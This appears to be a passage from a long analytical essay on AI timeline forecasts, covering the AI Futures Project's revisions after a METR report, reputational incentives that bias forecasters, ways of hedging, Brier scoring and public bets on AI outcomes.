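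By the same calculation, Kokotajlo should have expected an uplift of about 2.5 and a pace of about 1.4 in November. This is rough, because it applies his figure for coding to all of a researcher's work. If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, the acceleration that remains is also about 1.4, so Kokotajlo's August inputs were about right and METR's report gave him little reason to change his forecast. If METR is right about AI's share, uplift had grown more than twice as fast as he thought.

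### Filtering the model

The *AI Futures Model* produces thousands of possible futures by drawing its inputs at random from ranges that each forecaster finds plausible. To account for METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures that matched its estimate for November. The median arrival date of SAR in those futures was February 2027.

This is a standard way to update a model, but it works badly when very few runs survive. In 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7 by November, and those few did so because they had drawn unusual inputs. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, and AI with such good judgement soon leads to an SAR. If the real acceleration had a cause that the model leaves out, the surviving runs would be the wrong ones to forecast from.

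The group's second filter suggests that this is a real problem. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. Most of the runs that fitted November had evidently been below that level in the spring, so they were accelerating faster than Anthropic seems to have been.

Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
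| Filtered model, matching 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if the software loop takes off | Some time in 2027 |
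| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

All but one of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods are not fully independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and several rely on the same acceleration. If experimental compute caused much of that acceleration, the dates that rely on it would all be too early. Some dates could also be too late, because extending the recent trends in taste, reported uplift or automated tasks leaves out any further speedup from automation.

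The group has not determined why its August model failed. It considered both different inputs and changes to the model's structure, and called its analysis highly preliminary. One of the main possible causes is how the model treats coding when AI is close to automating all of it. Filtering could correct wrong inputs, but a wrong structure would also affect the filtered dates.

### How the press described the changes

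When the group published its new model in December 2025, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2030, but several newspapers exaggerated the delay by measuring it from the scenario's date. They also presented the new date on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, though the site at the time showed results for Lifland's inputs by default.

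In November 2025, before these articles appeared, the group had added a note to the scenario explaining that its authors' medians were later than 2027. Afterwards it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs and wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error.

November's change caused a similar confusion. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains METR's finding well, including that the 80% is a guess. But its summary says the SAR forecast moved five months earlier. Five months is how far the measured acceleration was ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. In August Kokotajlo gave SAR even odds of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027, so his forecast moved by considerably more than five months.

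Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, made a similar change at about the same time, moving its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). Its agreement would strengthen the case for the earlier date if it had separate evidence, but adds little to the extent that Sentinel was also responding to METR's report.

### Sound updating or overreaction

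The best defence of the AI Futures Project is that its forecasters gave consistent reasons for changing their dates. They moved the dates later in December 2025 partly because they expected AI to speed up research only slightly until it had automated coding. They reversed that judgement when METR reported a large speedup, and it would have been stubborn to keep the later dates after losing a main reason for them.

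The forecasts have moved both earlier and later since *AI 2027*, whereas Lifland's had moved only earlier before it. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and he then moved it to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. He had started from the view that people who work on AI are biased towards short timelines. Five revisions in a row to earlier dates suggest that he was changing his mind too slowly in those years, though a median can drift in one direction even when someone updates correctly.

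Mowshowitz thinks the November updates in general are in the right direction, but that many look like "people fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. A forecaster could have made both mistakes, by ignoring the companies until November and then trusting METR's central estimate too much.

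How much the forecasters should have changed their estimates depends on how unlikely METR's report would have been if SAR were not close. Suppose a cautious forecaster gave SAR a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. To call it likely, at 55%, they would need evidence that was about seven times as likely if SAR was coming by then as if it wasn't. If they expected METR to report such an acceleration half the time when SAR was a year away, they would have to expect one only about 7% of the time otherwise.

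That is plausible if METR is right to attribute the result to AI, since an acceleration of this size was very unlikely under the group's August models. It is much less plausible if a company could get the same result by giving its researchers more chips. If METR would make such a report 20% of the time even when SAR was far off, the forecaster should move from 15% to only about 31%. Someone who started at 30%, which would not be surprising for Kokotajlo, should reach 52%. So under the same cautious interpretation of METR's report, Kokotajlo could be justified in calling SAR likely in 2027, but a colleague who was much more doubtful in August would not be.

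The evidence so far suggests that the group revised its forecasts in the right direction, but that its more cautious members may have gone too far. Their view that SAR is likely in 2027 depends heavily on METR's 80% figure, which outsiders can't check. Kokotajlo's revision is easier to defend because it was smaller.

The August forecasts may have had a more basic fault, which is that they were too confident. Their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would raise the pace to 1.7 by November, so if AI really had done so, the model was probably overconfident. The surveys had pointed to much faster growth in uplift than the group assumed, and although the group had good reasons to discount them, it could have put more weight on the chance that they were right. In 2025 Lifland allowed for unknown errors by making his dates later than his model's. But such errors can also make a model's dates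 too late, so allowing for them in August would have meant a wider range, with more probability on both early and late dates.

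## Why the two ways of being wrong are not punished equally

Employers, funders, colleagues and journalists see the dates that forecasters publish, and they don't treat all errors alike. Someone who predicts a takeoff in 2027 will be reminded of it throughout 2028 if nothing happens. If takeoff comes in 2030, someone who predicted 2050 will also be wrong, but so may nearly everyone else. Forecasters who care about their reputations may shift the date they give in public, perhaps without noticing, and a simple model shows how far.

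### The cheapest date to name

Suppose a forecaster has to name a single date for a milestone. If the milestone arrives after that date, the forecast was too early, and the forecaster faces a reputational penalty of *a* for each year of error. If it arrives before that date, the forecast was too late, and the penalty is *b* per year. These penalties include lost funding, lost invitations and the lower opinion of colleagues.

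Let F be the chance, in the forecaster's own view, that the milestone arrives by the named date. Moving the date slightly later saves *a* per year if the milestone still hasn't arrived, which has a probability of 1 − F. It costs *b* per year if the milestone has arrived, which has a probability of F. The cheapest date is the one where these balance:

*a* × (1 − F) = *b* × F, so F = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

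The table applies this to the forecaster who gave a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) an 18% chance of arriving in 2027 and a median arrival date of late 2030.

| Reputational costs | Chance of arrival by the named date | Date named |
|---|---|---|
| Too early costs three times as much (*a* = 3*b*) | 75% | End of 2035 |
| Both cost the same | 50% | Late 2030 |
| Too late costs three times as much (*b* = 3*a*) | 25% | Mid-2028 |

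The first and last dates are more than seven years apart, though the forecaster believes the same thing in every row. If the forecaster were more certain, with beliefs that followed a bell curve centred on the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of 18 months, the 25% and 75% dates would be only two years apart. Reputation can therefore distort a forecast more when the forecaster is less certain.

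The penalty may not grow with each year of error. If an audience finds every miss equally embarrassing, the safest choice is the single most likely year, which for this forecaster is 2027. If only false alarms are embarrassing, *b* is zero and the safest choice is the latest possible date.

### Who pays for which mistake

People remember a false alarm as crying wolf, and some make that accusation before a forecast has had time to fail. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within five to twenty years. Critics soon accused him of crying wolf, though his range runs to 2043. A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and when January 2000 passed quietly, many people concluded there had never been a problem. Forecasters of a takeoff could expect the same reaction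 if their warnings led governments to slow AI down.

Failing to warn of a fast takeoff is usually less embarrassing than raising a false alarm, because so many people make the same mistake. But attention, money and standing among peers can make failing to warn the more damaging mistake for some forecasters.

For a long time, an academic who predicted human-level AI within a decade risked looking unserious to the people who review papers and grants. Fifty years was a safe answer, since respected colleagues gave it too. Because the penalty for guessing too early (*a*) was so much larger than the penalty for guessing too late (*b*), the academic would name a date later than their median estimate. That pressure must be weaker now that prominent researchers talk openly about a takeoff, and in some departments it may have reversed.

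Company leaders raise money based on what their companies might build. Predicting a late date could send investors and recruits to a rival, while missing an early one seems to do little harm, so leaders have an incentive to predict early dates. Todd found that company leaders were the main group to expect too much, which fits this incentive, but sincere enthusiasm would produce the same error. But leaders also have some reason to play down a takeoff, since talking about one invites regulation.

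A safety campaigner who predicts an early date gains attention and urgency, but a false alarm can damage the credibility of a whole movement, including people who never endorsed the date. Campaigners may also consider how much harm each mistake would do to the world. If preparing unnecessarily does little harm and being unprepared for a takeoff would be a disaster, they should want people to prepare early, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. But this doesn't justify telling people that an early takeoff is likely.

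These pressures conflicted over the title of *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky later complained that the title traded credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. In the group's survey on the name, Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like". He now thinks his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. It was the only one of his three without a year or a deadline. Others defended the published title because they doubted any alternative would have attracted as much attention.

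A professional sceptic has built an audience by arguing that claims about AI are exaggerated. Conceding that a takeoff may be close would disappoint that audience at once, whereas failing to warn of a real one would do little harm to the sceptic's reputation until AI does something that nobody can explain away. The sceptic therefore has even more reason than the academic to predict a late date.

### Whether anyone would keep score

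A false alarm becomes apparent in an ordinary year, when journalists have time to write about it, while a missed alarm becomes apparent during or after a takeoff, when people would have more urgent concerns or might be dead. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise face equal penalties for naming a date too early or too late, but thinks there is a two-thirds chance that nobody will care about old forecasts once the milestone arrives. The expected penalty for naming too late a date falls to a third of what it was. The date with the lowest expected penalty then moves from the median to the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 75% likely to have arrived.

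This argument works better for the end of a takeoff than for the approach to it. People are already judging past forecasts in 2026. Todd has published his review of the forecasts that were too slow, and he quotes Gary Marcus's "pure fantasy" against him. If a takeoff lasted two years, people would have two years to blame the forecasters who missed it, and newspapers would presumably still be publishing the day after an SAR arrived. If everything went well, people might have more time than they do now to settle old arguments. So for many forecasters, a missed alarm probably damages their reputation less than a false alarm, but it still does some damage.

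### What economists found about forecasters

The idea that it is safer to be wrong along with others is old. In his *General Theory* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that worldly wisdom teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to ...". He was describing an investor who goes against the crowd. If the investment succeeds, people think the investor was rash, and if it fails, they show little mercy.

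Scharfstein and Stein modeled this in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). One manager decides whether to invest, and a second sees that decision before making their own. The second may have private evidence that the first was wrong. But skilled managers tend to receive the same evidence, so agreeing with the first manager looks like a sign of skill. If both fail, observers can blame bad luck. The second manager may therefore do better by copying the first and ignoring the private evidence, even though this is wasteful for everyone else. In a comment on the paper, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed that managers would copy each other in this model even if skilled ones did not tend to see the same evidence.

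An AI researcher who has private reasons to expect an early takeoff is in the second manager's position if the field's leaders expect a late one. So is someone who doubts that takeoff is near but works at a company where everyone expects it next year.

Forecasters can have a reason to move towards the accepted view even when there is nobody to copy. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied forecasters who want to look well informed. Suppose the public expects AI to reach a milestone in 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight, so the honest forecast is 2035. If the forecaster announces 2035, an audience that assumes honesty will infer that the private evidence pointed to 2030. But the forecaster expects the true date to be about 2035, so they would look better informed if the audience thought their evidence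 had pointed to 2035. To give that impression, they have to announce the middle of 2037, halfway between 2035 and 2040.

Audiences can learn to allow for this bias, but then the forecaster can no longer convey an exact date. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) describes an outcome in which forecasts are no longer biased but are less informative. The audience can trust a forecast's direction but not its size, so it learns that the forecaster expects the milestone sooner than most people do, but not how much sooner.

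A contest with one prize has the opposite effect. A forecaster who correctly predicts a popular date shares the prize with many others. A more unusual date is less likely to be right, but fewer people would share the prize. Forecasters therefore give their private evidence more weight than it deserves. When Marinovic and colleagues combined this contest with the desire to look well informed, forecasters told the truth only if the two pressures exactly cancelled out.

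Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that a contest can make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. In their model, forecasters all hold the same beliefs, and employers pay them for accuracy and for the publicity of being right. If only publicity counts, they spread their forecasts across the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely each one is. If 100 such forecasters shared the beliefs of the one in the table above, 18 would name 2027, 14 would name 2028 and 9 would name 2030, and newspapers would report that experts were divided.

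To test the model, Laster and colleagues collected 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth published between 1976 and 1995, and grouped them by the forecaster's type of employer. Economists at industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed from the average forecast by 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who need potential clients to notice them, differed by 0.82 points and also made the largest errors. The business press encourages bold forecasts by praising each year's winner and ignoring the worst performers.

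In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that economists in an annual *Business Week* survey became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), their growth forecasts moved another 0.22 points away from the consensus with every ten years of experience. The change was largest among 11 people who had founded firms named after themselves, while those who stayed with one employer changed little.

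But Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, contradicted Lamont's result with data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and suggested that a difference between the two surveys' methods could explain the conflict. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey does not reveal who made which forecast, so nobody can become famous by giving an unusual answer.

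These studies show that forecasts vary with the forecaster's employer, but they can't show what the forecasters were thinking. People who set up their own firms may be more confident than other economists. In a study of interest-rate forecasts, Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann found that forecasters who departed from the previous consensus usually went too far. They thought real overconfidence explained this better than strategy did. Laster and colleagues reply that wanting publicity would produce the same pattern.

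Television audiences, for example, punish weather forecasters more for missing rain than for false alarms. Viewers who get wet blame the forecaster, while those who carry an umbrella for nothing hardly mind. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The government's forecasts were well calibrated, so the bias did not come from a lack of skill.

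Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, and economists learn every year. Someone who forecasts a takeoff may wait a decade to find out, so publicity and what colleagues currently think probably matter more, relative to accuracy, than they do for weather forecasters or economists.

### Accusations about AI forecasts

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at an AI safety organisation called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the blog post *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that predictions of imminent AI bring in money and influence, which gives people in the field a reason to make them and little reason to question them. She was especially suspicious of claims that AI was probably less than twenty years away but that the reasons had to stay secret, because outsiders couldn't check them. She presented her evidence as suggestive, not as proof. She was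 right about the incentive and about secrecy, but progress since then has made short timelines look much more plausible than the word "scam" would suggest.

Cotra has faced the opposite suspicion. When Scott Alexander reviewed her Biological Anchors forecast in 2026, one reader suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. The reader's theory was that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. The reader did not accuse her of deliberate deceit. The main evidence was that she later moved her date in the same direction as opinion around her, and said that thinking and conversation had changed her mind more than events had.

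Alexander replied that looking into the forecast had made him doubt this theory. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was working, so she had little freedom to choose a different number, and most of her other inputs were about right. She had rounded the study's figure down, but the date would have been much too late even if she had rounded it up. The reader answered that her 2022 revision had changed about five other things, all of which made the date earlier, so she must have had some freedom. This shows that she could have reached an earlier date, but not that embarrassment stopped her. She also made the revision before ChatGPT changed public opinion. The reader admitted that the theory was worryingly hard to disprove.

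In late 2025, Yudkowsky criticized Open Philanthropy more broadly in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Cotra had worked at the foundation, a major funder of AI safety research. He believed its staff had reached long timelines through bad reasoning, and that these views had controlled its funding and crowded out saner ones. He asked people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

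A researcher whose group the foundation had funded agreed that, roughly speaking, the foundation in 2020 expected AGI in about thirty years, but did not think it had tried to promote that view. The researcher had once asked a staff member for an opinion and got no answer, because the foundation didn't want the people it funded to adopt its beliefs. The researcher also argued that the foundation had worked hard on the possibility of AGI within two decades when most people were ignoring it.

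Another suspicion was that the foundation had held back Davidson's 2023 model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, until short timelines became respectable. The model appeared two months after ChatGPT. A researcher who had worked on it replied that the basic version existed by December 2021, and that Davidson then spent a year adding features and responding to comments. The researcher added that a large, dysfunctional organisation could hardly have noticed the shift in opinion, changed its strategy and published a polished report within two months.

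The same discussion contains better evidence that some people's private and public views differed. One participant recalled a confidential 2018 talk hosted by people close to Open Philanthropy. The hosts took short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly, because they feared that others would conclude AI was important to build without also concluding that it was dangerous. If this recollection is accurate, they kept quiet to influence events rather than to avoid looking foolish. With either motive, the public would have heard a later date than the hosts believed.

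### If 2027 passes quietly

Some people worry about what will happen if forecasters' early dates are wrong. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, predicts that an AI bubble will burst and urges the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI safety, to rethink its belief in imminent AGI. The author feared that forecasters would either reinterpret events to make their forecasts seem right or keep postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done every year since about 2018 with fully self-driving Teslas.

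One reader agreed that the movement would lose some credibility but argued that even a 10% chance of AGI soon justified its work. Others replied that the same money could go towards preventing nuclear war, and that some AI safety policies could do harm whether or not AGI was close.

The 10% argument reasonably defends the spending, but it protects a campaigner's credibility only if they said 10% in public. People who said a takeoff was likely in 2027 would still look wrong if the year passed without one, even if their grants were sensible. The damage could also spread to people who gave modest probabilities, since few members of the public will remember who said what.

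So far, doubters have had more mistakes to explain. The essay also described generative AI as having little practical or financial value to businesses, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown about twelvefold in a year. Sceptics can therefore lose credibility before any takeoff happens, though this growth doesn't show that one is coming.

### How much a motive should count

The research on economists makes it plausible that reputation affects AI forecasts, but nobody has shown how much, or even in which direction overall. The evidence about particular AI forecasters is mostly recollections, coincidences of timing and guesses about what people would have found embarrassing.

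Even a proven motive for making a forecast would not refute it. Suppose a company leader who wants to attract investors would announce that a takeoff is near 90% of the time if it is near, and 60% of the time if it isn't. A listener who gave a takeoff a 40% chance should move to 50% after hearing the announcement. If someone with nothing to gain would say the same thing 90% of the time when it was true and only 10% when it wasn't, the listener should move to 86%. The leader's motive makes the announcement much weaker evidence, but it is still evidence for a takeoff.

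A motive also matters only where the listener has to take someone's word for something. Outsiders have to trust METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, because they can't see most of the evidence. They can check Cotra's forecast because she published her inputs. Alexander found its main error by comparing those inputs with newer data, and he would have found it whatever her motives were.

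Readers of Alexander's review made a similar accusation against Ed Zitron, a technology writer and fierce critic of the AI industry. They suspected he was writing to please paying subscribers. One reader thought Zitron misunderstood the technology but found his analysis of AI companies' finances much more solid. It is better to judge a critic's arguments separately, as this reader did, than to accept or reject them all according to who pays him.

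A listener could use the model of unequal penalties to correct for bias. If company leaders are penalized three times as heavily for predicting too late as for predicting too early, "2028" from one of them means a 25% chance by 2028. But nobody knows the actual ratio, and listeners may be tempted to apply the correction only to people they already disagree with.

Researchers could measure the bias by asking a large group of AI forecasters for dates and telling a randomly chosen half that their names would be published with their answers. If the named forecasters gave later dates than the anonymous ones, they would likely be afraid of raising a false alarm. If their dates were more spread out than the anonymous group's, they would probably be competing for attention.

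## How forecasters hedge in public, and how to tell a fair hedge from an evasion

Forecasters who worry about their reputations can soften a forecast's wording as well as shift its date. Much hedging is honest, because nobody knows when a takeoff will come, and a forecaster who hid their uncertainty would mislead people. But some hedges make it impossible for the forecaster to be wrong. With a fair hedge, the forecaster can describe, before the event, an outcome that would count against them.

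### Seven common hedges

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This distribution is so wide that no single arrival date would embarrass him. It also gives little help to a reader choosing a career, since half the probability falls outside the 18 years between 2027 and 2045. It is still a fair hedge, because anyone can score each of the three probabilities when its date comes. A forecast of "some time between next year and 2060", with no probabilities, would be much harder to score.

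A forecaster can also say "could" or "may" without giving a number. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that a year later "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. That wording fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% one, so readers can't tell how much to prepare. It also lets the speaker seem to have foreseen the event if it happens, without having been wrong if it doesn't. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took more of a risk in February 2026. According to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. He gave no probability either, but his forecast will have been wrong if those tasks aren't automated by August 2027.

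A forecaster can publish a scenario instead of a forecast. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues called *AI 2027* their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". If events turn out differently, they can point to the second description. Concrete details give critics specific claims to dispute, but they also make the whole scenario less likely. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only an 11% chance of all happening. Readers tend to remember the date in the title and forget how unlikely the full scenario is. One co-author later argued that a scenario's date is fair if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers are open about that. The group published its probabilities separately, so readers could hold it to them.

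Some forecasts depend on a condition. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made theirs conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a condition protects forecasters from being judged wrong when their warnings persuade people to slow down. But a forecast is void if its condition fails, and companies could easily develop AI more slowly than is technically feasible. Readers also want a forecast that allows for a possible slowdown. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 20%, the overall chance is 42%. Forecasters could make this hedge fairer by giving the chance of a slowdown and saying whether a three-month pause would count as one.

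Loose definitions of AGI let both enthusiasts and doubters avoid admitting a mistake. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing models already counted as AGI. Someone who had predicted AGI by 2026 could cite that article and claim success, while someone who had predicted 2045 could use a stricter definition and see no need to revise. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes the writer Freddie deBoer, who expects AI to change much less than its enthusiasts do, complaining that such terms "let people move the goalposts endlessly". But strict definitions have drawbacks too. If AGI has to replace 99% of remote jobs, forecasters may end up arguing about the last 1%, where the law or customers might insist on a person.

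Frequent small revisions can keep the latest forecast from ever being tested. The essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* mocked this in late 2025: "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029." Its author accepted that revising is fine but saw no easy way to tell when a reasonable adjustment becomes the same mistake made again. The AI Futures Project partly answered this complaint the following April, when it moved its dates earlier and reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. The fair test is to judge every version of a forecast, which is possible only if the forecaster keeps the old ones public.

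Finally, a statement can cover both a normal and a rapid outcome. Narayanan said in July 2026 that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. That holds whether the economy changes slowly or fast, because fast change would count as a discontinuity. To be useful, the statement would need to include how likely a discontinuity is by some date. Kling's forecast also covers both outcomes, a normal period followed by upheaval, but he gives a probability and dates. He thinks deBoer has about a 60% chance of being right that the American economy will look normal in early 2029, and he expects many or all of deBoer's measures of normality to fail within six to eight years.

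### Scoring a forecast of TED-AI before 2028

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Brier score applies to a single probability, not a range, so the table scores 35%, 50% and 65% as separate forecasts.

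| Forecast | Score if TED-AI arrives before 2028 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, and someone who says 50% about everything will never do better. It still isn't an evasion, because a confident and correct forecaster would score much better. A forecaster who says only that TED-AI "could" arrive can't be scored.

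The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the best score if they state what they believe. Someone who believes 65% and says so expects an average score of

0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225 = 0.2275.

A forecaster who shades their estimate by 15 points to reach 50% expects a Brier score of 0.25, which is 0.0225 (the square of 0.15) worse than if they had reported their real estimate. That penalty is small compared with the effect of luck on the score for a single outcome, so someone who fears ridicule might gladly accept it.

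Scoring also works for forecasters who keep revising. Tournaments often score the forecast that stood on each day and average the results. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance for nine months and then 90% for the last three, and it happens at the end of the year. Scored by squared error, where lower is better, they average 0.48. Someone who said 60% all year scores 0.16, even though the reviser's final forecast was better.

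One outcome can't show which forecaster was calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 35%. If it arrives that year, a listener who had trusted them equally should favour the first over the second by only 65 to 35.

The same caution applies to a well-known disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. In late 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would be capable of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger records as a gold-medal performance. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, his Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. Both scores are bad because both men thought gold was unlikely. A listener who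 trusted them equally should move to about 67% in Yudkowsky's favour, which is a modest change. If AI had failed, the listener should have moved only to 52% in Christiano's favour.

More questions would help to judge between forecasters. If two forecasters gave 65% and 35% on each of 20 independent questions, and 13 of the events happened, the evidence would favour the one who said 65% by about 41 to one. Questions about AI are rarely independent, so 20 of them would give weaker evidence. The most useful questions are those on which the forecasters disagree and whose answers bear on the takeoff.

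Linked questions can also expose an inconsistency before any of them resolves. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 65% chance before 2028 and believes it can't arrive by then unless an SAR exists by the end of September 2027. They must then give an SAR by that date at least a 65% chance. If they say 50%, their forecasts contradict each other. And if September ends without an SAR, they should abandon the TED-AI forecast then, three months before its deadline.

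### Saying in advance what would count as failure

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its description of such AI included intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. But the company did not say exactly what would prove the forecast wrong or how likely the forecast was to come true.

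Ryan Greenblatt tried to fix this in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things with little or no human help: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of them by the start of July 2027, he would consider the prediction clearly wrong. He thought AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies, though outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best model private.

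Greenblatt also had to guess Anthropic's probability, because some of its statements used "we expect", which suggests more than 50%, and others used "could". He settled on about 50% and put his own estimate at about 6%. If the prediction fails, a listener who trusted both equally beforehand should favour Greenblatt's view by about 65 to 35. If it comes true, they should favour Anthropic's by about 89 to 11. Anthropic would therefore gain more credibility by being right than it would lose by being wrong, which is a fair reward for a bold forecast.

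To avoid waiting until 2027, Greenblatt worked backwards to what someone who believed Anthropic should expect along the way. He took the events of *AI 2027* and compressed them into 60% of the time:

| Date | What a believer in Anthropic's forecast should expect |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes engineering tasks that would take a person many months |
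| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Anthropic could reject these inferences, since they are Greenblatt's, but they make the disagreement easier to check. The September tasks seem to be late, since on Chan and colleagues' trend, AI would complete projects of several months only by mid-2028. But Greenblatt may have been too cautious in expecting AI to make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027. METR's main estimate for Anthropic implies an uplift of 2.4 even if the company's experimental compute grew by the same factor, and more if it grew less.

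Forecasters can also grade themselves, though this leaves them room to be lenient. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026, the result depended on how they averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction put progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. They preferred to average over categories, which was less flattering. Readers had to trust that choice, so it would have been better to announce the method when they published the scenario.

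An outside grader has less reason to be generous but can still change the criteria. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* guards against this by stating what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts on Aschenbrenner's essay. Sceptics can make the same kind of commitment. Taylor Lunt imagined gloating over *AI 2027* at Christmas 2027, then realised that his gloating wouldn't count unless he had registered his own forecast, so he published one in *My AI Predictions for 2027*.

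### Bets on the end of the world

A bet makes people agree on the exact terms and pay if they are wrong. But money is a poor stake if one side expects it to lose its value. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they are right, and someone who expects enormous wealth may not care about another $10,000.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) got round this by paying Yudkowsky in advance. He sent $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan explains that the pessimist gets extra money to spend before the end, and the optimist makes a profit if the end doesn't come. The bet is still open. Caplan later made a second bet on the same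 terms with Greg Colbourn, paying $250 in advance for a repayment of $500.

Yudkowsky could think the end is much less than 50% likely and still find the two-to-one bet worth taking, because he can earn interest on Caplan's $100 until 2030. If he could earn 5% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $189, and the bet would be worth taking at any probability above about 6%. The bet also doesn't test whether a fast takeoff happens, since Caplan wins if one comes and people survive it.

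Paying in advance has other weaknesses. The optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay the money years later, and a pessimist who saves it for the repayment gets little benefit from having it. Yudkowsky could also lose reputation on such a bet but not gain any, because everyone would be dead if he won. The money matters more if it is spent on preventing the disaster. A sceptic who proposed another bet to Colbourn gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports.

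Bets on the economy avoid some of these problems. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession won't count. Only humans count as people under the terms, however official statisticians treat AI.

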